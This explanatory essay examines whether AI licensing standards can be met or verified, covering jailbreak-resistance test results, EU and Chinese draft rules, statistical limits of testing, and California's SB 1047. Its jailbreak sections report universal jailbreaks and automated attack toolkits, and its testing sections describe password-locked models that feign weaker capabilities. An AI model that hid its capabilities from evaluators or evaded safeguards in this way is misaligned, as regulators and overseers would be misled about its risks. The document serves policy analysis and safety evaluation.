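# AI Licensing Standards That Developers Cannot Meet or Verify

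## How AI licensing works and how its standards can fail

An AI license is official permission to do something with an artificial intelligence system that the law otherwise forbids. It may cover training the system, releasing it to the public, or using it inside the company that built it. Governments already license nuclear reactors, new drugs and aircraft designs in a similar way. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and the heads of AI companies have proposed licensing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

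To get a license, an applicant must meet a compliance standard, which sets out what the applicant must achieve or show. The standard for aircraft is long and demanding, but manufacturers meet it and inspectors can check that they have. For frontier AI, it is much less clear that anyone today could write a standard that developers could meet and inspectors could check. A legislature might unknowingly set a level of safety that no developer can reach, or require proof that no evidence can supply. People often confuse these two faults with each other and with the more ordinary problem of a rule that is expensive or badly worded.

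### What a license covers, and who decides

A licensing regime is any arrangement under which nobody may develop or release an AI system until an authority permits it. A statute can create one, and informal practice can too, if officials can stop any release they object to and developers know it.

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, identifies three stages of frontier model development at which a government could require a license: assembling a large cluster of specialized chips, training the model on them, and deploying the result. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a license for its data center, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the model to customers. A government could also issue a single license at the outset, with conditions that apply through release.

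The obvious time to check an AI model is before release, as with drugs and planes, but Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave reasons to start earlier. Thieves can copy a model before its release. Developers also test and use their models internally well before release, and a company might never release a model at all, selling only what the model helps it invent. Concern about internal use has grown as companies use each model to help build the next. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, finds it practical, at least in principle, to require a check before a model is used this way, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that the model is safe enough. Enforcement is also hard. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal to copy the aviation system, rates secret internal use among the problems that need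 the most further work.

Smith sees no US government agency as a clear fit for granting the licenses. The Commerce Department has experience with export controls and AI testing, the Energy Department has its national laboratories and long experience guarding nuclear secrets, and many people would prefer a new agency. All of these options are awkward because most people who understand machine learning work in companies and universities.

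The rules must also assign the burden of proof, which lies on the party that loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In licensing, that is usually the applicant. Anderljung and colleagues would grant a license to a deployer that "demonstrated compliance" with safety standards, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly describes approval as requiring companies to demonstrate safety before they may market a product.

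Drug law shows how much it matters who bears that burden. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat that its laboratory had checked for flavor, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring firms to submit evidence of safety, though, as *Certified Safe* recounts, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only 60 days to refuse before the firm could sell. Such a deadline shifts part of the burden back onto the regulator, because any doubt it cannot resolve in time counts in the applicant's favor. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials.

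### Approval regulation and its neighbors

Drug licensing is the standard example of approval regulation, in which permission depends on tests that the applicant must run or undergo. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define it as requiring two powers. The regulator must be able both to make a firm test its product before going further and to use the results to decide whether the firm may proceed.

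Other regulatory tools do not require a developer to get approval first, as licensing does. Under disclosure, a developer only has to report information, such as its test results. Registration puts a developer or a model on a government list, which Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, compare to checking a box. In an audit, an outside examiner compares a company's conduct with a set of rules, but the findings need not determine whether the product ships. Under liability, a developer is free to release a product but must pay if harm follows.

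A policy's name does not always show whether it is a licensing system. American pesticide "registration" involves a government review of costs and benefits and works as a license. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two House members introduced in July 2026, includes licenses but would not license models. It relies on published information, incident reports and independent verification, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Its licenses would go to the outside assessors, although the commerce secretary could suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported.

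Carpenter and Ezell also list the conditions that let approval regulation work for drugs. The product is an identifiable molecule developed by a known firm. Toxicologists know most of the possible harms, such as liver damage, and can estimate their probabilities. The regulator can see that the firm is developing and testing the drug. Frontier AI fits most of these conditions poorly. A model changes whenever someone trains it further or builds new software around it, and nobody has a list of its possible harms that compares with a century of toxicology. Carpenter and Ezell add that this does not prove approval regulation impossible for AI, since the missing conditions could develop with time and policy.

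### From the 2023 proposals to 2026

The idea of licensing AI reached a wide public on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Altman suggested a "combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of sophistication and called for a new agency that could grant and revoke licenses.

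*Frontier AI Regulation*, an influential early case for licensing, followed in July, with 24 contributors from universities, research institutes and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It supported licensing only for the highest-risk AI, where other approaches looked inadequate, and warned that licensing the models of 2023 could impose excessive burdens. It also acknowledged that the field lacked the robust, comprehensive evaluation methods required to put the necessary standards into practice.

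In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) summarizes as a licensing regime for AI developers. The framework never became law. Under it, an independent body would have issued the licenses, and applicants would have had to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing and incident reporting, and to submit to audits. These requirements concern a company's practices rather than how safe its model is, and a company can fairly easily show, for example, that it keeps an incident log.

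Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, drew on experience with broadcast licenses to argue that a license mainly excludes others, which enriches the firms that hold one, and that freely available models would escape licensing anyway. Guha and colleagues doubted that regulators could write the standards. A general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate, whereas a crash test can imitate the accidents that cars actually have. The industry's mood also shifted. In May 2025 Altman told senators that the country needed regulation that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) noted was far from his 2023 testimony. Ball's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* argued in April 2026 that the risks of AI are too varied for one licensing body to handle.

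In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that led Anthropic to switch off its new model, Claude Fable 5, for all customers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that the government had in effect established a licensing regime, though no statute had created one. By July the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both favored some form of mandatory gate before release, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. In early December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found several bills in circulation in Congress, a voluntary accord between the companies and President Trump, and still no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.

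### Four different faults

Developers can meet a costly standard if they spend enough time and money. Aircraft certification takes thousands of hours of flight testing, and clinical trials can take a decade, yet companies keep bringing out new planes and drugs. High costs may drive out small firms or delay useful products, which are serious objections, but some developers still get licensed.

A vague standard leaves open what would count as meeting it. Lorica makes this complaint about proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI. It is unclear, for example, whether a programmer using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count. Better drafting can often fix this kind of vagueness.

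A standard is attainable if at least one developer could meet it with existing methods and still have a product worth releasing. Almost any developer could satisfy a rule against harmful answers by shipping a model that refuses every request, but a standard that only such a model can meet is not attainable. Guha and colleagues point out that a regulatory goal may be out of reach because the technology for it does not exist, and give watermarking as an example. Some proposals would have AI companies hide a signal in everything their models produce, but in 2024 experts still disputed whether anyone could do this reliably for text. Because the definition depends on existing methods, an unattainable rule may become attainable later, and some people favor strict rules partly in the hope of forcing that to happen.

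A standard is verifiable if evidence available when the decision is made can show whether it is met. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that the main American, European and Chinese frameworks assume that regulators can assess a system's risk before deployment, although no finite set of tests can guarantee how a neural network will behave in the unlimited variety of real use. Even a precise standard can be unverifiable. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits the expected number of casualties from a commercial space launch to 0.0001, and engineers can calculate whether a given launch complies. If a legislature applied the same figure to an AI model, the rule would be clear, but nobody would know how to calculate whether the model complied.

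Attainability and verifiability vary independently, as four invented rules show.

| | Evidence at the time of decision can show whether the rule is met | It cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable | The model refuses at least 99 percent of 5,000 dangerous requests that the examiner reveals on the day of the test. | The model will play no part in any disaster that kills 100 people in its first five years of use. |
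| Not attainable | The model answers 100,000 hard factual questions, skipping none, without one error. | Nobody will ever find a way to make the model help with a crime. |

Many models would probably satisfy the five-year rule, but on release day nobody can show which. A regulator who insists on proof will therefore refuse some systems that meet the standard (false refusals), and one who does not will eventually license a system that fails it (a false approval). The rule about factual questions has a different problem: no applicant passes, and everyone can see that. If the regulator enforces it to the letter, it is a de facto ban, meaning a licensing rule that in effect permits nothing. The rule about crime has both problems. In addition, one successful trick proves that a model breaks this rule, but even a million failed attempts do not prove that it complies.

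When a standard is unverifiable, the outcome of a license application depends almost entirely on who bears the burden of proof. If the applicant must show compliance, every application fails, regardless of the model. If the regulator must show a violation, nearly every application succeeds. People who think frontier AI is too dangerous to release on trust may consider universal refusal the right result. That position is coherent, but it is an argument for a ban and has to be defended as one.

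### Verifiable by whom

Three parties may need to know whether a model meets the standard, and they see different evidence at different times.

A developer needs to know whether its model meets the standard before it applies, so that it can judge whether an application is worth making. It has the model, the training records and its own test results. The regulator needs to know when it makes its decision, and often sees only what the developer shows it. Volkswagen fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with devices that lowered emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. The company could verify that its cars broke the standard, but regulators could not establish what was happening until an employee told them in August 2015. *Certified Safe* describes a similar danger in AI, since researchers have shown that a developer can lock a model with a password so that it imitates a weaker one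 until someone supplies the password.

An agency may also know something the developer does not, such as what is in its private tests. Private tests are harder to cheat on, but a developer that does not know their contents cannot be sure beforehand that it will pass.

A court judges last, perhaps years later, and may have the best evidence because it can see what happened. But it must decide whether the developer met the standard at the time of release, and warning signs look more obvious after a disaster. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have left much of the judgment to this stage. A standard that can be verified only in hindsight can support a lawsuit but not a license, which somebody has to grant or refuse in advance.

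When no applicant can meet the written standard, or show that it has, something else must decide who gets a license. How much discretion does that give the regulator, and what keeps officials from using it to favor some companies and punish others? What does a developer gain by making its model safer if a safer model is no more likely to be approved? How much would change if the government tested the systems itself instead of relying on developers' evidence? Direct testing might make some unverifiable standards verifiable, but it is harder to see how it could help with a standard that no model meets.

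## Standards that no developer can meet

A standard can be unattainable for several reasons, and the reason decides whether money, research or better drafting would help.

### Degrees of unattainability

Some standards set conflicting goals. Legislators often want AI to be accurate, private, transparent and unbiased, but Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) argue in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* that no system can always satisfy all these goals together.

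A fairness requirement can be contradictory on its own. Suppose a law covers programs that predict which borrowers will default, and requires a program to treat two groups equally in three ways. It must catch the same share of defaulters in each group, its warnings must be correct equally often, and it must wrongly flag the same share of reliable borrowers. Suppose each group has 1,000 borrowers, and 500 in the first and 200 in the second will default. A program that catches 80 percent of defaulters, and whose warnings are correct 80 percent of the time, will flag 500 people in the first group (100 wrongly) and 200 in the second (40 wrongly). It therefore wrongly flags 20 percent of the first group's 500 reliable borrowers but only 5 percent of the second group's 800. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a general proof in 2017 that if the groups default at different rates, only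 a program that never flags a reliable borrower can pass.

Other standards require something that may be possible but that nobody yet knows how to do. Watermarking, which Senators Blumenthal and Hawley mentioned in their licensing framework, may be an example, at least for text. Research can make such a standard achievable, though nobody can promise when.

A developer can also meet some strict standards by giving up what people want from the product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a mild version of this tradeoff. The safeguards against cyberattacks on the company's new flagship model, Sol, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. They also obstruct some harmless users, who can retry their requests on a weaker model. If OpenAI kept tightening the safeguards, Sol would eventually be useless to security engineers, who look for the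 same software flaws that attackers do. People can reasonably disagree about when the safeguards would become that strict, and therefore about whether a given standard is attainable.

Finally, some standards may be attainable only for a few rich firms, and these work like a ban for everyone else. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. In 2023 Amazon rented out that chip for between $1.44 and $4.10 an hour, so the search would have cost roughly $1 million to $3 million at those prices. OpenAI can afford that, but most university laboratories cannot. Guha and colleagues warn that licensing could in this way impede useful safety research and leave the market to a handful of companies.

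### Can any model resist every jailbreak?

Suppose a licensing rule required a model to withstand every jailbreak, meaning every way of getting it to do what its safeguards should block. No system tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) would have met that standard. AISI has tested companies' safeguards by posing as an attacker, and in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* it reported finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. The attacks drew out forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would have given it.

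The defenses had still improved. AISI tested two leading systems released six months apart with requests for help with biological weapons and similar misuse. Its experts needed 10 minutes to break the first system's safeguards and more than seven hours to break the second's, and AISI expected that a novice would take far longer. Progress was much slower in other areas of misuse. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break, and the strength of the safeguards depended mostly on how much work the company had put into them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were especially hard to defend because users can easily remove the safeguards and the developer cannot repair copies it no longer controls.

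Results from 2026 are mixed. In February, AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Decoder reported that AISI's testers later took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

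The most encouraging result came in July from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a toolkit that recombined known jailbreak techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. The toolkit found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, and breaking Grok's cyber safeguards cost only $24. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that an attacker using its tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one for either model, if one exists. FAR.AI cautioned that this was "not a certificate of safety", because it had simulated a low-effort attacker and deliberately left out some attacks.

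Stronger attackers did break Sol. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch of GPT-5.6, some within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's findings by the security company Penligent. AISI's testers had much more access to the system than ordinary users do, which probably explains much of the difference from FAR.AI's result. Fable 5 is the closest to an exception, because FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. But AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* notes that an alleged narrow jailbreak, one that works only in particular cases, led the US government to act against Fable 5 in June 2026. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* says the restrictions lasted from June 12 to June 30.

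No model in these tests has withstood every kind of sustained attack, and with present methods no developer could meet a rule that required complete resistance. Resistance may not improve steadily either. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI noticed while preparing GPT-6.2 in the fall of 2026 that jailbreak resistance had slipped, and adjusted what the models refuse.

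A regulator could ask for less, for example that a model withstand a set number of hours of expert attack, or that nobody find a jailbreak above a certain severity. The second option needs an agreed scale of severity. Anthropic complained in 2026 that none existed. By November of that year, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a first version of one for cybersecurity, Business Standard's *Explained* reported.

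### Data without errors

The European Union and China have both written unattainable duties into draft AI rules, and both took them out before adoption.

Under the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, a company must put a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, through a conformity assessment before selling it. This is looser than licensing because in most cases the company does the assessment itself, but it still may not sell the system if it cannot truthfully declare that the system meets the requirements. Article 10(3) of the draft required the data used to train and test the system to be "free of errors and complete". Violations of Article 10 were in the draft's highest penalty band, along with prohibited practices, and carried fines of up to €30 million or 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

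No large data set meets that description. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller checked ten of the most widely used test sets in machine learning and estimated that on average at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong. The Commission may not have meant the words literally, since an explanatory passage in the same draft asked only for data that were "sufficiently" free of errors. But a company relying on that reading would have risked a large fine. The national governments added "to the best extent possible" to their version in 2022. The final text of 2024 kept the phrase and halved the maximum fine, to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover.

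In April 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft measures for generative AI that would have required providers to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate. The draft also would have required everything the system generated to be true and accurate, which no chatbot of the time could have achieved. In July the regulator and six other agencies issued a milder version.

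| | Draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| EU, training data | Free of errors and complete | Free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible" |
| China, training data | The provider guarantees truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | The provider takes effective measures to improve them |
| China, generated content | True and accurate | The provider takes effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |

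In each row, a duty to achieve a result has become a duty to make an effort. Many firms could meet the new version. By the end of August 2023, Chinese regulators had let Baidu and several other companies open their chatbots to the public, which the regulators could hardly have done under the April wording without ignoring it. (They later added numerical tests.) The drawback of the softer wording is that officials now have to judge how much effort is enough, which neither text defines.

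Both drafts went through consultations in which affected companies could object. An absolute duty may well survive if the people writing the rule never hear from anyone who would have to comply, or do not believe the objections they hear.

### The case for a bar that nobody can clear

Some people would keep such a duty precisely because nobody can meet it. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

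1. A sufficiently capable AI system could do harm on a scale that nobody could repair.
2. The developer creates this risk and collects much of the profit, while most of the people exposed to it never agreed to it.
3. Anyone who imposes a grave risk on others should first show that the risk is acceptably small.
4. At present no developer can show this for the most capable systems.
5. So developers should not build or release those systems until somebody can.

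ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of human extinction, proposes a law that comes close to this in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. It would ban developing or deploying any AI system without a safety case, which ControlAI describes as a robust argument that the AI will not use its dangerous capabilities. The regulator could revoke a violator's license, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges.

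The claim about irreparable harm holds for some AI systems at most. More than a billion people already use AI without such a catastrophe, although this is weak evidence about much more capable models. The argument therefore supports a strict standard only above some threshold of capability, and the choice of threshold matters a great deal. ControlAI would require a license to train any model with more than 10^25 calculations, which OpenAI's GPT-4 had probably passed by 2023.

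Drug and nuclear regulation follows the principle that whoever creates a risk must justify it. Regulators in those fields still approve products they know will occasionally hurt somebody, because they require only that the risk be acceptably small. A rule that disqualifies a model after one successful jailbreak allows no failures at all. The principle supports requiring a good safety case, but it does not by itself support requiring perfection unless a single failure could be catastrophic.

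Supporters can reply that the difference hardly matters because the stakes are so lopsided. Suppose releasing a model would bring 100 units of benefit, and a catastrophe would do a million units of harm. Release is then worthwhile only if it adds less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. Tests that cannot distinguish a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in 100,000 risk cannot show whether the model meets that threshold, and a mistaken refusal does far less harm than a mistaken approval. This is a good argument for waiting if better tests are on the way. If they are not, the wait becomes permanent and the benefits are lost every year.

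### The case against it

Opponents point out that a model can fail a standard that demands perfection and still do more good than harm. Every system AISI tested could be broken, but AISI still thinks safeguards are worthwhile because they delay dangerous abilities from becoming cheap and widely available, which gives governments and companies time to prepare. OpenAI makes a similar case for releasing GPT-5.6. In its tests, the model was better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them, so OpenAI argues that defenders would gain from having it early. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but a regulator ought to weigh this sort of benefit.

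A standard that no developer can meet is a de facto ban, because it blocks useful models along with dangerous ones. Opponents add that a legislature should decide whether to ban a technology, and should debate the measure as a ban. Legislators who vote for a safety test may believe that good products will pass it, and an agency with a general power to set standards could impose a ban without any legislative vote on one. Opponents conclude that lawmakers should either set a standard that somebody can meet or propose the ban openly.

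The complaint about democracy is strong against an accidental ban but has little force against ControlAI, which says openly that AI systems must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks. Legislatures have also enacted absolute standards on purpose. In 1958 the US Congress banned food additives at any dose if they were found to cause cancer in people or animals. Chemists later learned to detect far smaller traces, and the rule applied to pesticide residues that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered negligible. A federal court held in 1992 that the agency could not make an exception for them. In 1996 Congress replaced the rule for pesticide residues with a standard of "reasonable certainty" that they would do no harm.

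The claim that a model refused a license may be safe enough is harder to settle. People can compare harms and benefits from experience when the risk is ordinary misuse, such as fraud, but not when it is a catastrophe that has never happened. Supporters of the strict standard say this missing evidence is what they are asking for. Much of the disagreement is about whether a particular model could plausibly cause such a catastrophe.

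In practice, a standard that no developer can meet stops only those who apply for a license or whom the authorities can catch. The early critique *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* pointed out that the computation needed to train an image-recognition program to a given level of performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. If language models follow a similar path, more and more people will be able to build a forbidden system, and licensing will delay such systems by a few years at most. Supporters might welcome that delay if somebody used it to work out how to make the systems safe.

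### Can a strict standard create the means to meet it?

In technology forcing, a government deliberately sets a standard that industry cannot yet meet, hoping the requirement will push industry to find a way to meet it. If this works, developers can eventually meet the standard.

The standard example is the limits on car emissions that the US Congress set in 1970. Carmakers had to cut carbon monoxide and unburned hydrocarbons by 90 percent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by the same percentage a year later. They could not sell a new model without a federal certificate that it met the limits, so the certificate was effectively a license. Manufacturers said they could not comply, and the National Academy of Sciences reported in early 1972 that the technology was not yet available.

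The law allowed the EPA to postpone the limits for one year if companies had tried in good faith. The agency refused in 1972, and the carmakers sued. In February 1973 a federal appeals court sent the decision back to the agency. The judges noted that some 28 percent of American workers outside farming depended on the industry, and they doubted that officials would ever use their power to shut it down. The EPA then granted the extra year but set interim limits strict enough that most 1975 cars came with catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust. Honda, then a small carmaker, had already shown that one of its engines could meet the original limits without a converter.

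After more postponements, new cars met the original target for hydrocarbons in the 1980 model year and largely met the one for carbon monoxide in 1981. Congress had meanwhile relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides, and cars did not have to meet the original figure until the mid-1990s. The industry missed every deadline in the law, but new cars still became far cleaner than they would otherwise have been.

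California imposed a similar requirement on handguns. A 2007 law required new models of semiautomatic pistol to stamp microscopic characters in two places on each cartridge case when fired, so that police could trace a gun from cases left at a crime scene. The rule took effect in 2013, after the state certified that patents no longer restricted the technology. Manufacturers said they could not do this reliably, and none introduced a new model that complied in the following decade.

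A gun industry group asked the courts to strike the law down, citing a maxim in California's civil code that the law never requires impossibilities. The state's Supreme Court refused in the summer of 2018. It held that the maxim could help a court interpret a statute, and perhaps excuse someone who had failed to comply, but that judges could not use it to invalidate one. A federal appeals court upheld the rule against a Second Amendment challenge that same summer. The legislature then reduced the requirement from two places to one, but this had no effect. In March 2023 a federal judge, Cormac Carney, blocked the rule and two other required safety features, finding that no handgun on sale anywhere had all three. He relied on the right to bear arms and a 2022 US Supreme Court decision that had strengthened it. The state did not appeal the part of the ruling about microstamping. Later that year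 it passed a new law that would require microstamping from 2028, but only if its justice department first found the technology viable.

Much of the contrast comes from what companies stood to lose. Every new car needed a certificate, so a carmaker that did nothing risked losing its whole American market. Carmakers also faced suppliers eager to sell them converters and a competitor with an engine that worked. California, however, let gun makers keep selling pistols it had already approved, and they could sell new ones in other states. A gun maker that solved the problem would mainly have helped other states impose the same rule.

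Car emissions also allowed for partial success. Engineers could measure progress in grams per mile, and officials could set an interim limit that was hard but possible to meet. A pistol, however, either stamped a readable code in the required places or did not qualify, and the state had no power to accept a rougher version temporarily. People also disagreed about whether the problem could be solved. Engraved firing pins had worked to varying degrees in tests, and manufacturers had little reason to find out whether they could do better.

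An AI rule could have either result. If it applied only to new models, companies could keep selling the old ones, as gun makers did, and the old ones may be easier to break. AISI jailbroke one system in 10 minutes, but a system from six months later lasted seven hours. This shows that jailbreak resistance can improve quickly with investment, much as emissions did. A regulator could first require the level of resistance that the best-defended models have reached, then raise it every year or so, leaving weaker developers time to catch up.

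A rule demanding complete resistance would offer no such steps. Even the stepwise version has a problem that the EPA did not face. The agency could run every car through the same driving test, but people who attack AI models keep inventing new methods. A new method could cut the time an attack takes from seven hours to a few minutes the day after a model gets its license.

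## Standards whose fulfillment cannot be shown

A developer's model may meet a safety standard even if the developer cannot prove it. The evidence comes mostly from tests, and a test shows only what the model did on one occasion. That is enough if the standard concerns performance on a fixed exam, but safety standards usually concern something broader, such as how often a model will fail once millions of people use it, or what it could help a skilled person with bad intentions do.

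### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a regulator will license a chatbot only if it gives dangerous advice in fewer than one in a million conversations. The developer tests it on n conversations, sampled at random from the kinds people actually have, and finds no dangerous advice. What can the developer conclude about the true failure rate, p?

The chance that any one conversation goes well is 1 − p. If the conversations are independent, the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)^n. When p is high, a clean record takes remarkable luck, so the record counts against high values of p. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value that would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out satisfies

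(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on a failure rate is about 3/n after n trials with no failure. Three hundred conversations without a failure show that the rate is probably below 1 in 100. To show a rate below 1 in a million, the developer needs about three million conversations without a failure, or about 4.7 million in all if one fails.

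An AI company can run many copies of a model at once, so it can manage the three million test conversations needed to show that fewer than one in a million produces a dangerous answer. But a chatbot that holds a billion conversations a day could meet that standard and still give 1,000 dangerous answers daily. Cutting that to one a day would mean a rate below one in a billion. Showing this would take three billion tests without a dangerous answer, and a person or program would have to judge every answer correctly.

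Flight software engineers faced this problem decades ago. Aviation authorities expect catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need three billion hours of operation without failure to show this, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method could measure such reliability without an impractical amount of testing.

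Testing two safeguards separately does not show how often both fail together, because they may not fail independently. Suppose 3,000 clean tests of each of a chatbot's two safeguards show that each fails less than once in a thousand attempts. If they fail independently, both will fail together less than once in a million attempts. But a request in an obscure code might well get past both. If one in ten of the requests that get past the first safeguard also gets past the second, the combined rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Butler and Finelli examined the same assumption of independence for flight computers that run separately written programs as backups for each other, and found it as hard to establish by experiment as the low failure rate itself.

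### Attackers do not choose at random

The rule of three works only if the tests resemble conditions after release. That is a fair assumption for drug trials but a poor one when people are trying to break a model.

A model might give out instructions for making a nerve agent only if the request contains a particular string of characters, which appears in one request in a trillion. Three million random tests would almost certainly miss the string, and so would ordinary users. But an attacker who found it could post it online. The failure rate would then be 100 percent for anyone who used it, although the model had not changed.

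A sample is stronger evidence when it covers nearly everything. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city survey in which nobody reports a burglary. This is good evidence that there were none if 99 percent of residents have answered, and poor evidence if 10 percent have. Nobody can test anywhere near 99 percent of a language model's possible prompts. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 text fragments has 10^500 possible prompts that are 100 fragments long, vastly more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

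A developer can sample attackers instead of prompts. If 30 expert teams each spend a week attacking a model and none succeeds, then by the rule of three, the next team has at most about a 10 percent chance of success. A regulator could use this evidence, but the estimate holds only if the next team has about the same skill, time and knowledge of methods as the first 30. It doesn't cover a criminal group that spends six months on the attack or starts after somebody publishes a new technique.

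### Proving that a model cannot do something

A developer could avoid these difficulties if its model lacked the ability to do harm. A model with no knowledge of virology cannot help anyone make a virus, however cleverly they ask. Developers make inability arguments in their safety cases, claiming that a model lacks a harmful ability. A typical inability argument has four steps.

1. To cause the harm, a person would need the model to perform a certain task.
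2. Testers asked the model to perform that task, or an easier one that it would have to master first.
3. The model failed, although the testers did everything they could to help it succeed.
4. So the model cannot perform the task, and releasing it does not add to the danger.

The third step is usually the weakest. Medical researchers have the same trouble with side effects. When a trial finds none, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. The rule of three accounts for the number of patients, but it cannot correct for researchers who never ordered the blood test that would have revealed the problem.

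Thorough testing matters a great deal for AI because a finished model can do much more with help. Testers can word the request better, let the model use a web browser or a calculator, allow it a hundred attempts instead of one, or train it further on examples of the task. In 2023 Tom Davidson and three colleagues surveyed techniques like these and found that most improved performance at least as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have, usually at a tiny fraction of the cost. A model that fails a test may therefore pass it days later, after somebody has built better software around it.

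In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues found that further training on a few good examples of a task was often enough to bring out the hidden abilities of password-locked models without the password. So testers who can train a model on expert demonstrations have a decent chance of finding what it can do. Their chances are lower if no expert can demonstrate the task, and the most worrying abilities may be ones that no human has.

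Inability arguments are most convincing when the model falls far short. It was clear without elaborate tests that the language models of 2019 could not design a weapon. As models improve, the margin shrinks, and the argument fails before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. Anthropic reached this point in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. The company had not shown that the model could give serious help to someone making biological or chemical weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. It released the model with stricter safeguards. A law requiring the company to rule out the danger would have stopped the release.

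### SB 1047 and its changing standard

California's legislature debated such a law for much of 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 that February. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which was probably more than any developer had yet used. It was meant to prevent "critical harms," such as a biological weapons attack that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage. Developers would have judged their own models instead of waiting for an official to approve them, so the bill would not strictly have created a licensing regime. But it still required developers to show something about their models, and the drafters repeatedly changed what they had to show.

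| Version (2024) | What the developer had to show | If it could not |
|---|---|---|
| February | That it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | It could still train and release the model with safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained |
| Early June | "Reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one | The same |
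| Late June | A safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm | It could not lawfully train the model |
| August | "Reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The state attorney general could sue |

The February bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required a developer to decide, before training a model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination," meaning that it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability with a margin for safety. A capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts modified the model to bring it out. This required an inability argument that covered outsiders' future modifications to a model that did not yet exist. The developer had to certify any positive determination under penalty of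 perjury.

A developer could also make the determination if its model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than another model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. The developer of the most capable model in the world could not use this easier route.

A coalition of industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill required developers to test a model before making the determination, but barred them from training the model until they had made the determination. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) replied that the coalition had misread the bill, which required developers only to decide whether they could make the determination. The committee thought most developers probably could not make it before training, but the bill let them train the model anyway if they protected it from theft, built in a way to shut it down and wrote a safety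 plan.

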